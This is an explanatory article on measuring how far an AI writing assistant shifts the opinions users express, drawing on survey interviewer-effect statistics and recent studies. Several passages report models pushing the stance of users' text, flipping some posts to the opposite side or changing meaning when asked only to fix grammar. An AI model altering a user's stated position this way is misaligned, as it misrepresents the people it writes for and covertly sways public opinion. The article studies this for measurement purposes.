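# Estimating how far one AI writing assistant shifts the opinions its many users express

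## Interviewer effects and why a single writing assistant is a special case

An AI writing assistant is a program, built on a language model, that drafts text from instructions, completes sentences the user has begun, or rewrites finished passages. Much of what people write with it takes a position, as in a product review, a letter to a council, or a comment on a news story. If the program tends to shift those positions in one direction, even slightly, every text written with it may carry the same small shift. Estimating the size of that shift is a statistical problem, and survey researchers have worked on a similar one since the 1920s.

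In a telephone or door-to-door survey, an interviewer asks the questions and records the answers, and so stands between the respondent and the recorded answer. A writing assistant similarly stands between a person and a text. The survey methods for separating an interviewer's contribution from a respondent's opinion are therefore a sensible place to start. But statisticians built them for surveys with dozens or hundreds of interviewers, whereas one assistant can serve every user, which changes what the formulas mean.

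### How interviewers change answers

Survey organisations try to make interviewers interchangeable by asking them to read every question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up vague answers without steering the respondent. But *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005) describes interviewers who interpret questions in their own way, skip some answer categories or probe badly. Respondents also sometimes react to the interviewer's race, age, sex or dialect, even when the interviewer does nothing wrong.

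Weakly held opinions seem to be the most susceptible to interviewer effects. The survey researcher Charles Cannell suggested in 1953, as Schnell and Kreuter report, that people facing an unfamiliar topic want to give a reasonable answer, do not know what one would be, and look to the interviewer for signals. Schnell and Kreuter's German survey on fear of crime fits that account. Neighbours might well share such fears, yet for most items the interviewer accounted for more of the similarity between answers in one area than the neighbourhood did. Studies disagree on whether opinions in general are more susceptible than facts. Several found that they are, but several later ones, some of them larger, did not.

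Interviewer effects come in two forms. Interviewer variance is variation in answers caused by interviewers influencing respondents differently. Interviewer bias is a shift in answers that all the interviewers share, or that one particular interviewer causes. Suppose half the interviewers in a survey raise support for a policy by two points and the other half lower it by two. The overall figure stays about right, but it varies more from survey to survey than the sample size suggests. If all of them raise support by two points, the figure is two points too high, and nothing in the data reveals the error because every interviewer's results are shifted equally.

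Interviewers do sometimes bias answers in the same direction. Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, cite one study in which respondents claimed better grades than they had earned, and another in which people more often favoured federal help for African Americans when an interviewer asked the question. Research on such bias is scarce because detecting it usually requires a true value for comparison, which survey researchers rarely have. Most studies instead examine variance between interviewers, which can be estimated from the survey data alone. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, point out that interviewers' characteristics and behaviour can bias answers even when this variance is low.

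### From Indian crop surveys to the US census

The standard design for measuring interviewer variance comes from India. *An Investigation of Response Variance in Sample Surveys* (O'Muircheartaigh, 1999) traces the idea of comparing several similar subsamples to the Norwegian statistician Kiaer in the 1890s. In the 1940s P. C. Mahalanobis applied it to fieldworkers. He drew several independent random subsamples of the same population, which he called interpenetrating, and wanted a different party of investigators to cover each. Chance alone should make the parties' results differ by a predictable amount, and any difference beyond that comes from the parties.

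Statisticians call a design interpenetrated when each interviewer gets a random subsample of the same population. The random allocation is essential because an interviewer who works only in a conservative district will collect different answers from one who works only in a liberal district, even if both are neutral.

In 1961 Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad published what became known as the US Census Bureau model. It treats a recorded answer as a true value plus a response deviation, and allows deviations within one interviewer's workload to correlate. Independent errors average out as the number of respondents grows, but correlated errors average out only as the number of interviewers grows. The model also defines variance relative to the "essential survey conditions", the stable features of the survey and of the organisation running it. Any effect those conditions have on every answer alike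 is therefore bias. A year later Leslie Kish published a simpler version, in which each interviewer adds a fixed amount to every answer they collect.

The Census Bureau tested for interviewer effects on a large scale. According to the National Academies' *Past Census Research Programs*, four districts in Ohio and Michigan assigned enumerators in 1950 so that researchers could study the differences between enumerators. Other districts tried alternatives, including having householders fill in the form themselves. The 1960 follow-up drew on about 320,000 housing units and a million people.

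Hansen's team concluded that correlated errors were a serious problem. *Morris Howard Hansen*, Waksberg and Goldfield's (1996) memoir of the bureau's chief methodologist, gives the example of an enumerator who consistently misreads one question and so ruins that item for a whole area. It reports that self-completed forms substantially reduced this kind of error and improved accuracy on most items. The census largely switched to mailed forms, ending procedures that had lasted 150 years.

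That is a friendly account (Goldfield had taught the bureau's methods abroad in the 1950s), and not everyone at the time agreed with it. In *The Pros and Cons of "Self-Enumeration"*, Bogue (1965) accepted that enumerators introduce bias and variance, but thought a small minority of them caused most of it. He read the 1960 results as showing more unanswered questions, no better coverage and no fewer classification errors, with signs of more such errors among poorer households. Enumerators also explain concepts, notice contradictions and jog memories, and households that fill in the form alone lose that help.

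Bogue's objection also matters for writing assistants. Removing the assistant removes its influence, but unaided text, meaning what the same or a comparable person writes without the assistant, is still an imperfect record of what the writer thinks. A clumsy writer may express an opinion less faithfully alone than with help. Unaided text is a reference point for measuring a change in expressed opinion.

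### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Kish's version of the model is short enough to write out. Put each answer on a numerical scale and let

answer = μ + b + e,

where μ is the population mean, b is the push of the interviewer who took the answer, and e is everything peculiar to the respondent and the occasion. The pushes average zero across interviewers and have variance σ_b². The remainder has variance σ_e². The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between interviewers:

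ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²).

If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who asks. If ρ is 1, every respondent of a given interviewer gives the same answer.

Suppose k interviewers each complete m interviews, with respondents allocated at random. The variance of the overall mean is then σ_b²/k + σ_e²/(km). Without clustering by interviewer, the same km answers would give (σ_b² + σ_e²)/(km). The first expression divided by the second is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of the mean:

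deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*The anchoring method*, a Statistics Canada article on estimating interviewer effects, takes 35 interviews per interviewer and ρ = 0.03 as typical values. The design effect is then 1 + 34 × 0.03 = 2.02, so the variance roughly doubles and the standard error grows by about 42 per cent. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If a hundred interviewers conduct 35 interviews each, their 3,500 answers estimate the mean about as precisely as 1,733 independent answers would.

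A correlation (ρ) that looks negligible can halve the effective sample size. In their guideline, Ackermann-Piek and colleagues treat ρ below 0.05 as a low effect that requires no action. That advice is reasonable only if each interviewer's workload is capped at somewhere between 10 and 50 interviews, as they also recommend.

Measured values of ρ are mostly small. For telephone surveys, Schnell and Kreuter give an average of 0.01 and say that values above 0.1 are rare. Groves and Magilavy (1986) analysed nine such surveys in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* and found averages from 0.002 to 0.02. At 50 interviews per interviewer, those averages imply design effects between 1.10 and 1.98. Estimates for single questions varied far more, from −0.042 to 0.171. The negative values reflect noise in the estimates, since a share of variance cannot be negative.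 Groves and Magilavy found estimates of ρ unstable with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most surveys employ, and doubted the inferences that earlier studies had drawn.

Face-to-face evidence is scarcer because random allocation makes interviewers travel all over the country. O'Muircheartaigh's largest example is the British Household Panel Survey, in which researchers randomised households among interviewers within small groups of neighbouring areas. About 3 in 10 of 820 variables showed a statistically significant interviewer effect. Interviewers and geography had roughly equal effects, and together they raised the variance of the median variable by 80 per cent. In Schnell and Kreuter's German survey, the median design effect was 2.0, most of it due to interviewers. O'Muircheartaigh also tabulates eight older investigations, on subjects from illness to aircraft noise, with average values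 of ρ between 0.006 and 0.036.

Across both kinds of survey, Olson and colleagues report a range of 0.001 to more than 0.20, with medians typically under 0.02. *The anchoring method* cites higher values, around 0.30, for physical measurements such as those that visiting nurses or interviewers take.

Small values produce large effects when each interviewer conducts many interviews. The same article describes a very large annual US telephone health survey in which interviewer effects multiplied the variance of some state-level estimates by 10 or more. Almost none of the roughly 1,000 papers using those data seem to have accounted for this.

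### One intermediary for everyone

Now push the workload to its limit. A deployed assistant is the model together with its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), its interface and its settings, as users meet it. Let one such assistant handle all n texts in a sample, one text per user. There is a single intermediary, so m equals n, and the effective sample size becomes

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

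As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. With ρ = 0.03 the ceiling is about 33.

| Answers or texts collected | Effective sample size, 35 per intermediary | Effective sample size, one intermediary for all |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17 | 17 |
| 350 | 173 | 31 |
| 3,500 | 1,733 | 33 |
| 3,500,000 | 1,732,673 | 33 |

With one assistant (k = 1), the variance of the mean is σ_b² + σ_e²/n, so adding users shrinks only the second term. The effective sample size therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ. A smaller ρ raises this limit, to 100 at ρ = 0.01 and 500 at ρ = 0.002, but both are far below the number of people who use a popular product.

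On a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, a ρ of 0.03 means that individual interviewers' effects have a standard deviation of nearly 9 percentage points. Averaging over a hundred interviewers reduces the standard deviation of their combined effect to less than one point. With a single intermediary with the same ρ, there is no averaging, so the standard deviation stays at nearly 9 points. The 0.03 comes from human interviewers, and an assistant's own figure could be much lower or much higher.

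The analysis so far treats the assistant as a random draw from a population of possible assistants, such as rival products or other versions the company might have released. This is appropriate if the question is about AI assistance in general, in which case a million texts from one product provide only as much information as a few dozen independent observations.

A different question is how the assistant now in use affects the opinions now being expressed. Here the assistant's push, b, is a fixed number. As assisted texts accumulate, their average stance (a text's position on a stated proposition, from against to in favour) converges on μ + b. Its standard error shrinks towards zero in the ordinary way, and no ceiling applies. But for anyone who wants to know what people would have written by themselves, b is a bias, and a larger sample does not remove it. In the Census Bureau's terms, the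 assistant is now one of the essential survey conditions.

The assistant's own output is not enough to estimate ρ on either reading, because estimating the variance between intermediaries requires at least two of them, and here there is only one. It is not enough to estimate b either, because μ and b appear only as a sum. Statisticians call such quantities aliased. Any split of the sum between μ and b fits the data equally well. For example, a population mildly in favour with a neutral assistant could produce the same data as a neutral population with an assistant that leans in favour.

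Separating the assistant's effect from its users' own opinions requires texts written without that assistant. Texts from rival assistants show how the products differ, but if all the products lean the same way, the comparison will miss the lean they share, just as a comparison of interviewers misses a bias common to them all. Comparing assisted text with unaided text avoids this problem. It also gives studies of writing an advantage over studies of interviewing, where researchers seldom know a respondent's true answer. People can still write without an assistant, so a study can observe the average signed difference in stance between assisted and unaided text, called the directional shift here.

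Such a study can be fairly small. *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, a 1951 Census Bureau paper, reported that for certain items a fairly small survey with careful training and follow-up gives the most accurate figure available, because it reduces other errors by more than it adds sampling error. By the same logic, a few thousand texts from a well-designed comparison can give a better estimate of how far an assistant shifts the opinions its users express than the complete logs of its output can.

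### Where the likeness to an interviewer fails

Applying these methods to a deployed writing assistant is a proposal that combines survey research on interviewers with separate research on the slant of language models' output. The interviewer research provides designs and formulas but no estimates for an assistant. How well the designs carry over depends on how closely an assistant resembles an interviewer, and in several respects the resemblance is poor.

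An interviewer influences an answer that somebody else gives, whereas an assistant produces the words. A record varies more with the intermediary when the intermediary writes more of it. Surveys have a rough counterpart to the assistant's role in the items that interviewers fill in from their own observation after the questions. In the British panel study, 76 per cent of these items showed a significant interviewer effect, against 32 per cent of those in the individual interview and 17 per cent of those on the self-completion form.

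Open questions, where the interviewer chooses which part of a reply to write down, provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In a small pilot study that O'Muircheartaigh reports, 43 per cent of open questions and 24 per cent of closed ones had ρ above 0.05. But the study had only five interviewers, and Groves and Magilavy found little difference between the two types of question. Still, there is some reason to expect an assistant to have a bigger effect than an interviewer, at least on a draft that the user does not edit.

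Many users edit the assistant's drafts, reject its completions or ask it for the opposite argument, whereas a survey respondent usually never sees what the interviewer wrote down. These interventions change how much of the assistant's push reaches the finished text, so measuring only its raw output misses their effect. The output also depends on what the user typed, but Kish's model gives each interviewer one fixed push for all respondents. An assistant might strengthen the arguments of a user who asks for a forceful letter and weaken those of a user who asks for a polite one. In that case b, the assistant's push, is an average over users and requests, and it changes when they do.

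The last difference, and the hardest to handle statistically, is that people choose whether to write with an assistant, and for which texts, whereas respondents do not choose their interviewers. People who use an assistant may have held different opinions to begin with. Interviewer research has a milder form of this problem. West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, include contact and recruitment among the tasks on which interviewers differ. If one interviewer persuades more reluctant people to take part than another does, some of the measured ρ reflects who answered rather than how the interviewer asked the questions. With writing assistants, this sorting happens before a study begins. Randomly assigning users to write with or without the assistant removes it. Where random assignment is impossible, the approach in *The anchoring method*, which relies on related variables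 that the intermediary cannot have altered, is a possible substitute.

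## Deciding which shift to estimate

Let Y₁ be the stance of the text a person produces with the assistant, and Y₀ the stance of the text they would have produced on the same topic without it. The directional shift is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over a stated population of users and topics.

Two careful teams could still study the same product and correctly report different directional shifts, for example if one counted everyone who had the button on their screen and the other counted only published posts. Drug trials had the same problem, and the pharmaceutical industry has widely adopted a guideline, ICH E9(R1), to address it. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) explains that trialists must state the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and how they handle "intercurrent events", such as a patient stopping the drug halfway. For a writing assistant, the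 intercurrent events are users ignoring it or discarding its draft. *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023) warns that data from ordinary practice need extra care because the populations are more mixed and the treatments and interruptions more varied; all of this applies to deployed assistants.

### The scale, the users and the topics

Stance scales can differ in their units without causing problems, but a scale that drops the sign cannot show which way opinions moved. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), so the scores show direction. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British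 adults write political paragraphs with and without AI, and readers then rated them. AI made writers seem more extreme, but the study measured extremity as distance from the midpoint of a 0–100 scale. If one writer moves from 30 to 25 and another from 70 to 75, average extremity rises by 5 points but the average directional shift is zero.

The population also needs weights. Averaging over people measures how far the typical user's expressed opinion moves, while averaging over texts measures how far the public record moves, which a few heavy users may dominate. Topics can count equally or in proportion to how often people write about them. Tsirtsis and colleagues drew up to 200 posts from each side of each topic, balanced where the data allowed. Balancing the sides suits the study of a model, but few products have users who split evenly on every issue, and the average shift depends on the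 split.

### Which version of the assistant

In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader that is supposed to preserve the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). The old tool had run for more than two years, but any estimate of its effect is now historical and is of little use for estimating the proofreader's effect.

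Changes that users cannot see matter too. Tsirtsis and colleagues added a line before the system prompt of gemma-3-12b-it, an open model from Google, and varied it from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones. As the line became more conservative, the model's push in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

No company is likely to ship a line that blunt, but a subtler one can be enough. The same team tested the feature on X that has the Grok model explain other people's posts, using 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's explanations took the post's side more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The gap was no longer statistically significant without the guideline in X's prompt that asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Grok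 was explaining posts rather than writing them, but a writing assistant's system prompt is just as easy to edit. An estimate should therefore specify every part of the deployed assistant, including the button the user pressed, and give the dates.

### What to compare the assisted text with

The easiest comparison is with the user's own draft. Tsirtsis and colleagues score the original post as x and the model's version as y, and take y − x as the shift. Each text serves as its own control, so differences between users cancel out.

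Many users never write a draft, though. Someone who types "write to the council opposing the bike lane" leaves no text of their own to compare with the model's. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by having every writer first compose a paragraph alone. The model then received that paragraph, the writer's bullet points, or only a number for how strongly the writer agreed. Readers rated the paragraphs from 0 to 100 on 20 qualities, most of them not about stance. The kind of request is part of the treatment, because it changed how much assisted paragraphs differed from unaided ones. The average difference was 10.5 points when the model had only the number, 10.2 when it had bullet points, 6.0 when it had to "improve" the full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it.

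Drafts are also unfinished. Anyone who revises one changes it, and the stance may move simply because somebody worked on the text again. Write D for the stance of the draft, H for that of a human revision and A for that of the assistant's revision. Then

A − D = (A − H) + (H − D).

Revising a draft can shift the opinion it expresses even without the assistant. With invented scores of 0.55 for the draft, 0.62 for a human revision and 0.70 for the assistant's revision, the assistant's shift is +0.15 measured from the draft but only +0.08 measured from the human revision.

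*ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison possible with a collection of essays by 86 people, mostly students, recruited at two universities in Pittsburgh. They all read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars and wrote an op-ed for or against them. An expert sent each writer personal feedback, and the writers then revised their essays, which grew from 516 to 568 words on average. H − D was probably not zero, because the instructions asked for "a clear position on the issue" and the scoring rubric behind the feedback rewarded a clear thesis. A writer who learns that their stance is unclear will probably sharpen it.

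Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave the first drafts and the same feedback to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the writers made their own revisions without a chatbot. The team compared word frequencies using a divergence that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under a general instruction to revise, claude-haiku changed the essays least of the three models, averaging 0.476, and gpt-5-mini scored nearly three times the human level.

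They also compared embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The writers' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, all in much the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. The writers had the same feedback as the models and their revisions did not move there, so the feedback alone does not explain the shift. Comparing the models' revisions only with the drafts would not have ruled out that explanation.

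But none of this measures stance. The claim that the essays drifted towards supporting self-driving cars rests on reading examples, some of them striking. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready. Asked to edit the grammar, claude-haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Measuring a directional shift would require scoring the stance of all 86 drafts and both kinds of revision.

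The size of the shift also depends on the wording of the request. The "minimal" edits came from the instruction "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows much more than minimal changes. Without the expert feedback, that instruction moved the embeddings by 0.347 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.240 for gpt-5-mini, while a request to fix the grammar moved them by 0.039 and 0.051. On a second set of embeddings, adding the feedback to the grammar request roughly tripled the movement for both models, as expected, since the feedback asks for changes to the argument. The finding that models alter meaning even when asked only to fix grammar is therefore weaker than it sounds.

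The best comparison depends on what people would have published without the assistant. For a social media post, that is usually close to the first draft. For an op-ed or a letter to a council, it is a revised text, so the author's own revision is the fairer baseline. Comparing the assistant's revision with a professional editor's would show whether the assistant shifts stance more than other help does, but few users have an editor.

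### Having the assistant, using it and publishing what it wrote

A company that adds an AI writing button may want to know how the button changed the opinions expressed across its platform. To estimate this effect of availability, the company offers the assistant to a random half of users and compares the average stance of the two halves, keeping everyone in their assigned half whether or not they use it. Researchers who run trials call this the intention-to-treat effect.

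It can be tiny even when the assistant changes texts a lot. LinkedIn's chief executive admitted that not many members used the AI writing tool, as Shibu (2025), in *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought*, reported. To recover the effect of use, divide by the difference the offer made to use:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share using it when offered − share using it when not offered).

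Compliers are people who use the assistant if they are offered it and not otherwise. Suppose the offer raises average stance by 0.01, and 30 per cent of those offered the assistant use it, while 5 per cent of the others use it anyway. The complier effect is 0.01 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.04. This effect applies only to compliers, and people who avoid such tools might respond quite differently.

The division is valid only if the offer affects stance through use alone, and if nobody uses the assistant only when it is withheld. The first condition is doubtful for writing tools, because a person who reads a suggested sentence and types something else counts as a non-user even though the suggestion may have influenced them. The estimate also depends on how much use counts as "use". In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 12 of the 55 people given a chatbot declined to generate their essay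 with it, though some may have asked it for facts or advice.

If members of the control group use a rival product, their texts are also written with AI help, so part of any shift that all the compared assistants share cancels out of the comparison.

Users can also take the assistant's version and never publish it. Imagine an assistant that rewrites 100 texts, moving half of them by +0.10 and half by +0.02. The writers reject half of the large moves and post their own version instead. The average shift is then:

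- +0.06 in the texts the assistant produced
- +0.035 in what readers see, because 25 of the 100 texts did not change
- +0.047 in the 75 assisted texts that went out.

All of these quantities are legitimate, but researchers have to state which one they report. Röttger and colleagues chose something like the last. Their writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and usually lightly. They strictly preferred it to their own in 63.0 per cent of cases and strictly preferred their own in 15.7 per cent. The team left the latter cases out of the main analysis, reasoning that those AI paragraphs would not circulate, and the results held when they were included.

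Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped every post whose rewrite changed sides, reasoning that a user would be unlikely to share it. When gemma-3-12b-it rewrote posts against feminism, 60.8 per cent came out in favour, so the main result for those posts rests on the remaining 39 per cent. The team reports that including the flipped posts did not change the overall pattern, but it would make the average shift larger. No one in the study was asked to accept or reject a rewrite, and Röttger's writers seldom edited, so it seems rash to assume that users would catch every reversal.

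An assistant may also lead people to write texts they would not otherwise have written. These texts have no unaided version, so Y₁ − Y₀ is undefined for them, and it is better to count them separately than to include them in the average.

### A push to one side, a pull to the middle and exaggeration

An average can hide what happens to individual users. Let x be the stance of the unaided text and f(x) the stance of the assisted one. Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse the case of a straight line, which they write as

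f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v.

Here v is the neutral point: a text that starts at v stays there, since f(v) = v. The slope m is the fraction of a text's distance from v that survives the rewrite. Subtracting x gives the shift for one text:

f(x) − x = (1 − m)(v − x).

Since m and v are the same for everyone, averaging over users only replaces x by its mean, x̄:

average shift = (1 − m)(v − x̄).

If m = 0.8 and v = 0.6, the assistant moves each user a fifth of the way toward 0.6. Three users at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would move by +0.08, +0.02 and −0.06, an average of +0.013. Other values of m and v give quite different patterns for the same three users.

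| Pattern | m | v | User at 0.2 | User at 0.5 | User at 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull to a point slightly in favour | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.013 |
| Push to one side | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.093 |
| Pull to the middle | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.007 |
| Push to the extremes | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.007 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that m lies between 0 and 1. Letting m exceed 1 extends their formula to exaggeration, in which texts move away from v. Röttger's finding of more extreme stances is a reason to allow for that. But when m exceeds 1, the relationship cannot stay linear to the ends of the scale. With m = 1.2 and v = 0.5, a text at 0.95 would land at 1.04, above the maximum of 1, so the real curve has to flatten. Separately, errors in scoring the unaided text reduce the fitted slope, which can make a faithful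 assistant look as if it pulls people to the middle.

The last two rows of the table have averages close to zero, although two of the three users moved noticeably, so a study that reports only the average would miss both effects. Both change the spread of opinion, because a straight line multiplies the standard deviation of stance by m. The pull to the middle reduces it by 20 per cent, and the push to the extremes increases it by 20 per cent.

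The average shift also depends on the population as much as on the assistant. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.6, users who average 0.3 shift by +0.06, and users who average 0.8 shift by −0.04. A population averaging 0.6 has an average shift of zero, even though its members at 0.2 and 0.9 shift as much as they would in any other population. Tests of the same product in two countries could therefore find opposite leans. The neutral point is closer to what people usually mean by an assistant's lean, and it is worth reporting with m and the average shift.

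A researcher who knows m and v can also predict the shift in a new population from its mean stance alone. If the relation is curved, the researcher needs the whole distribution of stances. Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted such curves to their data for use in a model of how opinions spread through a social network.

### Adding up over topics

Whether being "in favour" is a left-wing or right-wing position depends on the topic. When gemma-3-12b-it turned short arguments into posts, 31.6 per cent of its posts based on arguments against gun control came out in favour, while 0.2 per cent of those based on arguments in favour came out against. On the death penalty, 21.8 per cent went from in favour to against, and 0.3 per cent went from against to in favour. If each topic starts with equal numbers on both sides, the share of texts in favour rises by 15.7 percentage points on gun control and falls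 by 10.7 on the death penalty. In American politics both shifts are towards the left, and reversing the sign for the death penalty gives an average shift of 13.2 points leftward. Without that reversal the average is +2.5 points, which makes the model appear to have hardly any lean.

The plain average can still be useful, because an assistant might tend to make text more favourable to its subject, regardless of politics. When gemma-3-12b-it improved existing posts, it moved them in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Suppose the shift on a topic is a + cd, where a is this general tendency, d is the leftward push, and c is +1 if being in favour is the left-wing position and −1 if it is the right-wing one. Averaging the raw shifts gives a + c̄d, where c̄ is the mean of c over the topics. Multiplying each shift by its c before averaging gives c̄a + d. If the topics are split equally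 between the two kinds, c̄ is zero, so the first average equals a and the second equals d. Röttger and colleagues balanced their 100 propositions this way.

Their coding is for Britain, and other countries need their own. Some topics, such as cloning or school uniforms, have no obvious side, and it is more honest to report them separately than to force them into the average. Researchers should also settle the coding before they see any results. Otherwise they could decide whether nuclear energy is a right-wing cause based on which answer gives the more convenient average.

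## Measuring the stance of a text

To compute a directional shift, researchers need a stance score for every text. They can use human readers who do not know how a text was produced, classifiers trained on labelled examples, or language models that follow written coding instructions. All three methods introduce errors, which matter most for a directional shift when they differ between AI prose and human prose.

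### Readers, classifiers and language models

A blind reader receives a text and a question about it, and returns a rating. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 10,017 readers rated ten paragraphs each, so every paragraph received about ten sets of ratings. The instructions did not mention AI or say who had written the paragraphs. Readers use rating scales quite differently, so the team's regressions gave each reader a separate offset.

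Averaging over readers helps too. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between texts. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, ten readers give 0.81 and five give 0.68.

Keeping readers blind to AI use seems feasible. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants who judged whether news texts came from a person or a machine gave the two kinds nearly identical scores. But readers who cannot identify AI prose may still respond to it differently. In Röttger's data, writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), and AI assistance raised all three ratings. The AI may have changed the writers' positions, or readers may have mistaken confident prose for strong opinion. This distinction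 matters less for Röttger's team, which set out to measure perceptions, but a rating that rises with the quality of the prose is partly wrong as a measure of the position a text takes.

A trained classifier is cheaper per text. To build theirs, Tsirtsis and colleagues took human-written texts on each topic and averaged the embeddings of those labelled "in favor" and, separately, those labelled "against". A new text scores close to 1 if its embedding is nearer the first average and close to 0 if it is nearer the second. Five embedding models each produce such a score, and the final stance is an average of the five, with weights based on each classifier's accuracy on 40 held-out texts per topic.

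The ensemble correctly classified 90.1 per cent of the short arguments and 86.6 per cent of the tweets, with a low of 81.6 per cent on feminism. On abortion, the only topic in both datasets, accuracy stayed above 83 per cent even when the averages came from one format and the test texts from the other.

The score is the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, which is not quite the same as how strongly the text is in favour. A rewrite that states a mild opinion more plainly could score higher only because it is easier to classify. The accuracy figures also come only from human-written texts, although half of every comparison is AI-written. The scores moved as expected in the team's test with slanted system prompts, which shows that the ensemble responds to stance. But the test does not rule out that the ensemble scores all AI prose slightly too high, because the scores would still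 have moved as expected.

A model can also be trained to predict how readers would rate a text's stance. Röttger's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,756 rated paragraphs, and for new paragraphs the model's predictions differed from the readers' average stance rating by a mean of 6.15 points out of 100.

The third option needs hardly any training data. To classify Grok's explanations of posts about abortion, Tsirtsis's team gave gpt-5.4 a short instruction, 15 labelled examples and the claim to be classified, and the model answered "for", "against" or "neutral". A language model can also return a number, though its ratings may cover too little of the scale. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a model's ratings of 345 texts had about a quarter of the variance of scores from an embedding method. Some of that difference is probably noise in the embedding scores, which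 had larger errors. If a model compresses the scale, it shrinks the measured shift by the same factor.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Write each score as the true stance plus an error. Then

measured shift = true shift + (mean error on assisted text − mean error on unaided text).

Purely random errors average zero on both kinds of text, so the bracketed term is zero and only the interval widens. The widening can be small. If the errors of Röttger's fine-tuned model follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7.7 points, and with 1,000 texts per condition they alone would give the shift a standard error of about 0.34 points. A scorer that rates every text five points too high does not bias the estimated shift either.

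The measured shift is biased when the mean error differs between assisted and unaided texts, which statisticians call differential measurement error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case that applies here. Suppose a model scores assisted texts δ/2 too high and unaided texts δ/2 too low. The errors average zero over all texts, so an overall comparison with human codes finds no bias, but the measured shift is too high by δ.

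*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that an annotator with 95 per cent accuracy can still badly bias a result. For example, if half the texts are assisted and half are unaided, and the annotator errs only by labelling some assisted texts as in favour of a proposal when they oppose it, then a tenth of the assisted texts have the wrong label. This creates a false shift of 10 percentage points towards the proposal.

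*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated the same problem in a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0. An annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate, but each missed adverse events in only one arm of the trial, and they produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

Random error is more harmful with yes-or-no labels than with numerical scores. If a classifier correctly labels a fraction a of the texts in favour and a fraction b of those against, the measured change in the share in favour is (a + b − 1) times the true change. When a and b are both 0.9, a real shift of 10 points is measured as 8 points.

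### Evidence that style affects scores

The most direct evidence on stance comes from *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025), which compared posts that took the same position but differed in reading difficulty. Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to correctly label posts opposing marijuana if they were easy to read. If Mistral were used to score stance, an assistant that made plain prose more complex would seem to turn its users against marijuana even if no one's position had changed.

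The bias also varied by topic. Most of the models tended to label complex posts as supporting Barack Obama, but reading difficulty made little difference to how they labeled posts about abortion. The samples were small and all five models, including GPT-3.5, are old, so the size of the effect may not be the same in current models.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) reports a similar problem outside politics. Human readers and a language model blindly rated 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. The readers' ratings of the two groups differed significantly on 2 of 11 qualities, whereas the model rated the AI stories higher on all 11. On novelty, the readers rated the AI stories 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale, and the model rated them 0.70 points higher. If the readers are the standard,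 0.55 points of the model's 0.70-point gap are differential error. The same design would work just as well for stance.

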